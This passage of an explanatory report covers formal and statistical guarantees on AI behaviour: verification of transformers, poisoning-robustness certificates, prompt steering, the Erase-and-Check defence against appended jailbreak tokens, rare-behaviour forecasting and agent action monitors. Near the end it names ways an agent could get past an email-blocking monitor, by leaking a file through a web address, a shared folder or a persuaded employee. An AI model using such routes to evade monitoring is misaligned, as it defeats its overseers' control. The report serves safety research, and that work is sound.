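Compare this with a second car, the one mentioned earlier that loses its grip beyond 3. From then on, steering has no effect and the wind simply adds up, so x' = x + w. The long-run limits for the two cars, both starting at the centre, are:

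| Strongest push | Car that always grips | Car that loses grip beyond 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1.6 | 3.2 | None |
| 2.0 | 4.0 | None |

With pushes of up to 1.5, the cars behave identically. With a steady push of 1.6, the second car moves from the centre to 1.6, 2.4, 2.8, 3.0 and 3.1, then loses its grip and drifts away for good. A set of states sampled from tests with pushes of up to 1.5 would therefore look the same for both cars.

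A bound that stretches is therefore useful when engineers have estimated the disturbances from samples, because a small mistake in the estimate has only a limited effect. But the bound doesn't limit how large the mistake can be. Engineers might conclude from recordings, with high confidence, that the wind exceeds 1 in at most 0.23% of runs without learning how strong it is in those runs. A push of 20 would still carry the first car about 20 from the centre. The bound also holds only if the model is accurate at such distances, where engineers probably have the least data.

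### Joining a proof to a sampled set

Suppose someone has proved that a system recovers from every state in S, and 3,000 random test runs with faults have all ended in S. With 99.9% confidence, a new run under the same conditions has at most a 0.0023 probability of failing to recover. The proof adds no failure probability, but the conclusion is still limited by the probability bound, confidence level and test conditions of the sampling. If the faults in use differ from those in the tests, ε rises as described above, and a more rigorous proof doesn't prevent this.

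The figure of 0.0023 is an upper limit on failures. The true figure may be lower, because the proof doesn't cover what happens to runs that end outside S, and some of them might still recover.

If the proof depends on a second sampled quantity, the risks add. For example, the proof might also assume that the wind stays below some limit during recovery, and another 3,000 runs might support this with the same ε and β. The total probability of failure is then at most 0.0046, with 99.8% confidence instead of 99.9%. These bounds hold even if the two risks are not independent.

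*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) also uses samples to bound the gap between a mathematical model's next state and the average next state of the noisy system it represents, and gives a formal guarantee based on that gap. The bound for each state variable holds with probability at least 1 − β₁ − β₂. With 12 variables and every β equal to 0.001, the chance that at least one bound is wrong could be as high as 2.4%. The size of the gap also depends on a Lipschitz constant, so the guarantee needs known smoothness as well as samples.

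When a proof already provides the set S, engineers can count how many fresh runs leave it instead of fitting a set to the data, so every run counts as a test. If they fit a set anyway, it has to lie entirely inside S, because the proof doesn't cover any part outside S.

The runs must also include everything that can happen before recovery is complete. Suppose the car recovers from anywhere in [−2, 2], and a fault can shift it by up to 1.5 in calm air. If the car is at the centre when a single fault strikes, it moves at most 1.5 away, so 3,000 tests with one fault each would find no escapes. But if a second fault strikes one step later, when the car may still be 0.75 from the centre, the car can end up at 0.75 + 1.5 = 2.25, outside the set that the proof covers.

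## Can the reachable states of a language model or agent be bounded?

A language model takes text as input and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. An agent is a language model whose output can also trigger actions, such as editing a file or calling an online service. Both are closed loops, but their state is less obvious than a car's.

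*Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) describes a language model or agent as a set of nested loops. In the innermost loops, the network passes activations between tokens and from layer to layer. The next loop generates the text, and its state is the text so far. The outermost loop connects the model with the world, and its state is the context, which is everything the model has received and produced. The weights change most slowly, because only training updates them.

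An agent's state has to include its full context and every file and service it can affect, although nobody can observe all of them. For example, two agents with identical histories may get different results from running a program called "backup" if the program's file differs between their computers. Amo Alonso and Pavone acknowledge that the outermost loop is unknown, only partly observed and outside the model's control.

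### The choice of state decides what can be proved

Some activations are easy to enclose for every possible text. Many transformers, the networks behind most language models, normalise their activations by shifting and rescaling a list of d numbers so that they add up to 0 and their squares add up to at most d. If one number is a, the others add up to −a and their squares add up to at least a²/(d − 1), so a² is at most d − 1. In the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, d is 768, so no normalised value can exceed 27.7 in size. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to limit the growth of its enclosures. But the bound is the same for harmless and harmful texts, so we can't tell from it alone what the model will write.

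If the state is the text, the reachable set is often too large to be useful. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which gives about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. Programs also usually pick each token at random according to the model's probabilities, and the softmax function that produces those probabilities never returns exactly zero. In exact arithmetic, every text is therefore reachable from every prompt, so any claim that the model can never write a given sentence is false. One solution is to assume greedy decoding, in which the program always picks the most likely token, as *When control meets large language models* (2026) does. The alternative is to ask how probable an output is.

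The weights stay fixed during use, apart from faults such as bit flips, but someone who tampers with the training data can change them beforehand. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) defines two guarantees for this case. A generated token is stable if no change to up to k training examples can alter it, and valid if no such change can turn it into a particular harmful token. The certificate comes from counting the votes of models trained on separate parts of the data. Suppose 100 models vote on the next token, and 60 choose A, 30 choose B and 10 choose the harmful token C. If each poisoned example can change only one vote, 14 can't stop A from winning, but 15 could produce a tie between A and B, and 25 could produce a tie between A and C.

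If the state is the contents of a disk, you may be able to prove a bound without analyzing the neural network. An agent with read-only access can't change any file, whatever text it outputs, as long as the operating system enforces the restriction.

### Steering a model with prompts

*What's the Magic Word?* (2023) describes prompting in terms of control theory. The text already present is the starting state, the tokens a user adds are the control input, and the reachable set contains every output that some choice of those tokens can produce. The tests used models with 7 to 40 billion parameters and searched for control inputs of at most ten tokens. Some of these inputs made an output that had been among the least likely become the most likely. An output's low probability on ordinary text is therefore poor evidence that it is unreachable.

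The same paper proves an upper bound on the reachable set of a single self-attention head, the component that mixes information between tokens. The head's output is a sum of contributions from the original text and from the control tokens. To produce a desired output exactly, the control tokens must cancel any part of the original text's contribution that points in a different direction. According to the restatement of the theorem in *When control meets large language models*, k control tokens can cancel at most k times a fixed amount, so an output that needs more than this is unreachable. The bound doesn't extend to a full model with many heads and layers.

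In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) instead treat the whole model as a black box. They score each output on a scale, such as formality from 0 to 1, and divide the scale into N bins. They then run dialogues with randomly drawn inputs and record which bins the outputs reach.

If an output lands in a given bin with probability p or more, the chance that m independent dialogues all miss that bin is at most (1 − p)ᵐ. With N bins, the chance of missing at least one such bin is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. For ten bins and p = 1%, 528 dialogues are enough to hit every such bin with 95% confidence. As with the earlier sampling methods, the number of dialogues needed doesn't depend on the size of the model.

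Cheng and colleagues asked three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters for stories of a given formality and corrected the models over five turns. They counted a bin on the formality scale as controllable if the model could reach it from at least 90% of conversation openings. Without examples in the request, no model covered the whole scale. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B did, but SmolLM3-3B didn't.

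Among Qwen models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the larger ones covered more of the formality scale, but the largest still missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average. Choosing a formality level at random would miss by 0.33. Even the best image generator was typically off by 3.5 when asked for between 0 and 20 copies of an object.

Amo Alonso and Pavone call the part of the scale that Gemma3-4B failed to cover "provably-not-reachable". The theorem supports only the weaker claim that the chosen inputs rarely lead there. For example, an outcome that occurs in one dialogue in 1,000 has a 59% chance of not appearing in 528 dialogues. Cheng and colleagues report having checked that the requested formality values can be reached with some input. They also state that their guarantees don't carry over to other input distributions. This limit matters most for safety, because an attacker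 doesn't draw prompts from the tester's distribution.

### Holding an activation within limits

A controller can also change a model's internal activations. In one method that Amo Alonso and Pavone describe, a linear formula measures a feature such as negativity from a layer's activations. If the value is outside an allowed range, the controller makes the smallest change to the activations that brings the value back to the edge of that range.

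Suppose the activations are (3, 1), the reading is twice the first number, and the limit is 4. The reading is 6, so the controller changes the activations to (2, 1), which lowers the reading to 4. Each correction is defined to bring the reading within its limits, so it does this for any prompt.

The method does bound the reading, but it doesn't bound the text itself. Whether a low reading means that the text isn't negative depends on how well the formula, which developers fit to labelled examples, captures negativity. In experiments on Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, the method made the text less negative without making it less natural. A hostile prompt might still produce negative text while keeping the reading low.

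### Why transformers are hard to enclose

Attention computes the relevance of one token to another as the dot product of two lists of numbers. These products make verification hard, as *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) discusses, because an uncertain input makes both lists uncertain. The verification tool then has to multiply unknowns by unknowns, as it does when weights are uncertain.

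The softmax function then turns the relevance scores into weights that add up to 1. A tool that bounds each weight separately ignores this constraint. Suppose three tokens have weights in the ranges [0.45, 0.7], [0.2, 0.5] and [0.2, 0.4]. The first and third weights add up to at least 0.65, so the second is at most 0.35 and always smaller than the first. The ranges alone would allow the second weight to exceed the first, since 0.5 is more than 0.45. Zhang and colleagues keep the constraint that the weights add up to 1 in their enclosures, which are polynomial zonotopes with added equations.

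Long texts are a further problem for models that use attention, because a token can affect another at any distance without its influence fading, as Amo Alonso and Pavone point out. In some recurrent models, which update a fixed-size memory as they read, a token's influence fades by at least a fixed factor at every step. If it halves each time, a change has less than a thousandth of its original effect after ten tokens. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) studies how certified bounds for recurrent models shrink with distance in the text.

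### What transformer verification has shown

Zhang and colleagues verified properties of small but complete pretrained language models. They allowed every number in every token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token, to change by up to ε. The last column of the table shows how often a search found no violation of the property. A sound method could not prove the property more often than that.

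| Model | Property that must not change | ε | Certified | Not broken by search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | Sentiment of a sentence | 0.002 | 95% | 98% |
| GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) | Next token, compared with the 20 likeliest | 0.002 | 90% | 90% |
| GPT-2 small | Next token, compared with all 50,257 | 0.002 | 40% | – |
| GPT-2 small | Token with most attention, second layer | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% |
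| GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters) | Token with most attention, second layer | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% |

GPT-2 small is over 1,600 times as large as the biggest vision transformer in the VNN-COMP benchmark described earlier. But Zhang and colleagues calculate that the allowed change, an ε of 0.001 to 0.002, is only 3% to 7% of what is needed to swap a token for its nearest neighbour. The region therefore contains no real text except the original prompt. The dimensions they report for the second-layer tests imply inputs of only eight tokens, and each test on GPT-2 medium took about 45 minutes.

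The results for whole models and deeper layers are also not strict proofs. Enclosing one layer after another made the sets grow too quickly, so Zhang and colleagues replace the preceding layers with a single linear formula around the original input and add an allowance for its error. They have a proven limit on this error, but it is very loose; on a small test model, the error estimated from samples was at most 1.33% of the limit. The main results instead use the sampled estimate, doubled for GPT-2 as a safety margin. A search found no false certificate in 450 cases, which is some evidence that the estimate is large enough but doesn't prove it.

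Larger changes pose a different problem because they often do alter the model's prediction, and no verifier could prove it stable in those cases. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) found that replacing one word in a sentence with a synonym changed GPT-2's next-token prediction in 21% of cases.

Ladner and Althoff's proofs concern single layers of five open models with up to about 2 billion parameters. To interpret a layer, researchers often train a simpler network to imitate part of it. Ladner and Althoff prove bounds on how much the simpler network's output can differ from the original's when the input varies. Ideally, they would propagate a set of reworded sentences through all the earlier layers, but they write that verifiers don't yet scale to the full model. Instead, they run altered inputs through the model and take the convex hull of the activations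 at each layer.

Here too, the proof covers only part of the guarantee. It holds for every point in the hull, but only sampling supports the claim that the hull contains the activations that reworded sentences can cause. The limits were also too loose to preserve much of the interpretation. Even after the stand-in was retrained to be easier to verify, they guaranteed a place in the top 20 for only 2 or 3 of its 20 most active features.

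Other work covers smaller parts of a model. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) computes certified bounds for a single attention head in the GPT-2 architecture. None of these results bounds what even a small language model can write over a whole conversation.

### Guarantees around the model

*Vertex-Softmax* (2026) observes that researchers have turned to other kinds of guarantee for large language models. These guarantees cover a program wrapped around the model, a distribution of prompts, or an agent's actions, but not the worst case of the network's own computation.

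Erase-and-Check is a wrapper that, in its simplest form, protects against an attacker who adds up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful prompt to get it past a safety filter. The wrapper runs the filter on the prompt as received and on the 20 versions made by removing 1 to 20 tokens from the end, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. One of these 21 versions is the original harmful prompt, so if the filter flags that prompt, the attack fails whatever tokens were added.

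The proof needs no analysis of the language model. But it doesn't cover an attacker who rewords the request, and it can't help if the filter misses the original prompt. Checking more versions also gives the filter more chances to reject a harmless prompt by mistake.

### Estimating rare behaviour

When no enclosure is available, developers can try to estimate how often a model misbehaves. Ordinary testing gives a poor estimate because a model may answer billions of queries, and a behaviour that never appears in 10,000 tests could still occur many times a day.

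In 2025, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a way to forecast such behaviour from a smaller test. For each test query, they estimate the probability that the model's answer shows the behaviour, even if this is far too low for the behaviour to appear in a few attempts. They then track how the highest probability rises with the number of queries. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maximums, suggests that the negative logarithm of the highest probability falls as a power of the number of queries.

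For example, suppose the worst of 100 queries triggers the behaviour with probability 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 does so with probability 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, it will be about 2.7 for 10,000 queries and 1.8 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries would then trigger the behaviour about 1.7% of the time.

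Jones and colleagues tested these forecasts for behaviours such as giving dangerous chemical instructions, with up to 1,000 times as many queries as the original sample. Most forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the measured value.

The method assumes that queries in use come from the same distribution as those in the test, so a shift in distribution weakens the method, just as it weakens a coverage guarantee. The method also assumes that the pattern continues beyond the data. If a model misbehaves only after a secret phrase that appears in one query in a billion, the other queries may show no sign of it. Users can also break the pattern by sharing successful attacks.

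In 2024, Wu and Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, studied a more precisely defined version of the problem. For transformers with one to four layers, they specified exact input distributions, with each token drawn independently, and estimated how often a given token would be the model's top choice. The true probabilities, measured with about 4 billion runs, lay between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The estimation methods were limited to about 65,000 runs, in which even the most common of these outputs would appear less than once on average.

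Importance sampling estimates the probability of a rare output by drawing inputs that make it more likely, then weighting the results to correct for this. Suppose a model gives the output only if two particular tokens appear, each independently with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The sampler can instead draw each token half the time. The output then appears in a quarter of the runs, and each appearance gets a weight of (0.001/0.5)², or 4 in a million. The estimate is a quarter of this weight, which is the correct probability of one in a million.

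The alternative, activation extrapolation, fits a distribution to the model's internal scores and calculates the probability in its tail. If the usual top token outscores the rare token by 5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1, a normal distribution gives a probability of about 3 in 10 million that the rare token scores higher. This method needs no example of the rare output, but it relies on the distribution being accurate five standard deviations from its average, where there are no data.

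Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. However, importance sampling has to find inputs that lead towards the rare output. If a model responds only to an exact secret code, nearly correct codes provide no signal to guide the search. Wu and Hilton therefore argued that stronger worst-case guarantees would need new methods. Their inputs were also made of independent tokens, which are very unlike real conversations, so the results are better evidence about the methods than about the risks of deployed models.

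### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers think that advanced AI needs more than estimates. In 2024, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed an approach that they call "guaranteed safe AI". It has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
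- a verifier, which produces a proof, or a proven limit on the probability of harm, that others can check.

In this report's terms, the world model provides the dynamics and the disturbances, and the specification marks the forbidden states. The proof is relative to the world model, so even a correct proof may not apply to the real system if the model leaves something out.

Critics doubt that anyone can build a good enough world model. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that formal verification can't give strong guarantees against the threats people worry about most, because these involve the physical world. A proof that a new molecule won't harm anyone, for example, would need a far more detailed model of human biology than scientists can now build. It would also need accurate data about the starting state, such as the health of the people exposed.

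Attackers make this harder because they look for what the world model leaves out. The specification is also a problem, because nobody has a formal definition of harm that covers everything an AI system might do.

One reply is to restrict the task. Safeguarded AI, a programme led by Dalrymple and funded by the British research agency ARIA, set out to apply the idea to particular areas such as electricity grids. A grid has known equations, measured flows and limits that engineers can write down, so a world model is much more plausible there than for a general assistant. Under the plan, a "gatekeeper" would check the AI system's proposed actions against the model. Restricting the task seems a reasonable answer to the objection about biology, but a guarantee for a grid controller doesn't extend to a chatbot that can discuss anything.

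In a related argument, Amo Alonso and Pavone favor certificates as a policy instrument because developers can overfit or game a benchmark, while a certificate comes with explicit conditions under which it can fail. They go too far when they add that such certificates hold independently of any prompt distribution, because the one they use to illustrate reachability, from *GenCtrl*, holds only for the distribution the tester chose.

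### Bounding the actions instead

Another option is to limit the actions a model can take without bounding its behaviour itself. The agent monitors listed in *Vertex-Softmax*, such as AgentSpec and ProbGuard, take a similar approach by enforcing explicit rules on actions during use.

Suppose an agent must never send an email after opening a confidential file. A monitor can store a single bit, set it when the agent opens such a file, and block all emails from then on. The proof has to check only two kinds of action. Opening a confidential file always sets the bit, and no email leaves while it is set. The rule therefore holds for every sequence of actions, whatever the model writes and whatever a hostile prompt tells it to do. The same argument showed that the car stays in [−2, 2].

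The proof allows every possible text, so it largely avoids the need for a model of the attacker. It still needs an accurate account of how actions affect the world. Even if the monitor enforced its rule perfectly, the agent could leak the file's contents by copying them into a web address that it then visits, or by saving them in a shared folder from which another program sends emails.

Rules on single actions can also fail to limit their combined effect. A limit of £50 per payment doesn't bound the total unless there is also a limit on the number of payments. If the agent can make at most ten payments a day, it can't spend more than £500 a day, and proving this again requires no assumptions about the network.

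Tighter restrictions make an agent less useful. For example, an agent that can't send any email is not much help with correspondence. Restrictions on software also don't limit what people do after reading the agent's output. If the agent persuades an employee to send the confidential file, no forbidden action has passed through the monitor. Preventing that would require restricting the text the agent can produce or having a second person approve the email.

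Amo Alonso and Pavone argue that control at this outermost level should be the last line of defence, because the model has already finished its computation by the time anyone can intervene. They want controllers at every level, but nobody has yet combined them into a coordinated system. For now, proofs are strongest at the outermost level, because a rule about files or payments can be proved to hold for every output, even when no verifier can analyse the model itself.
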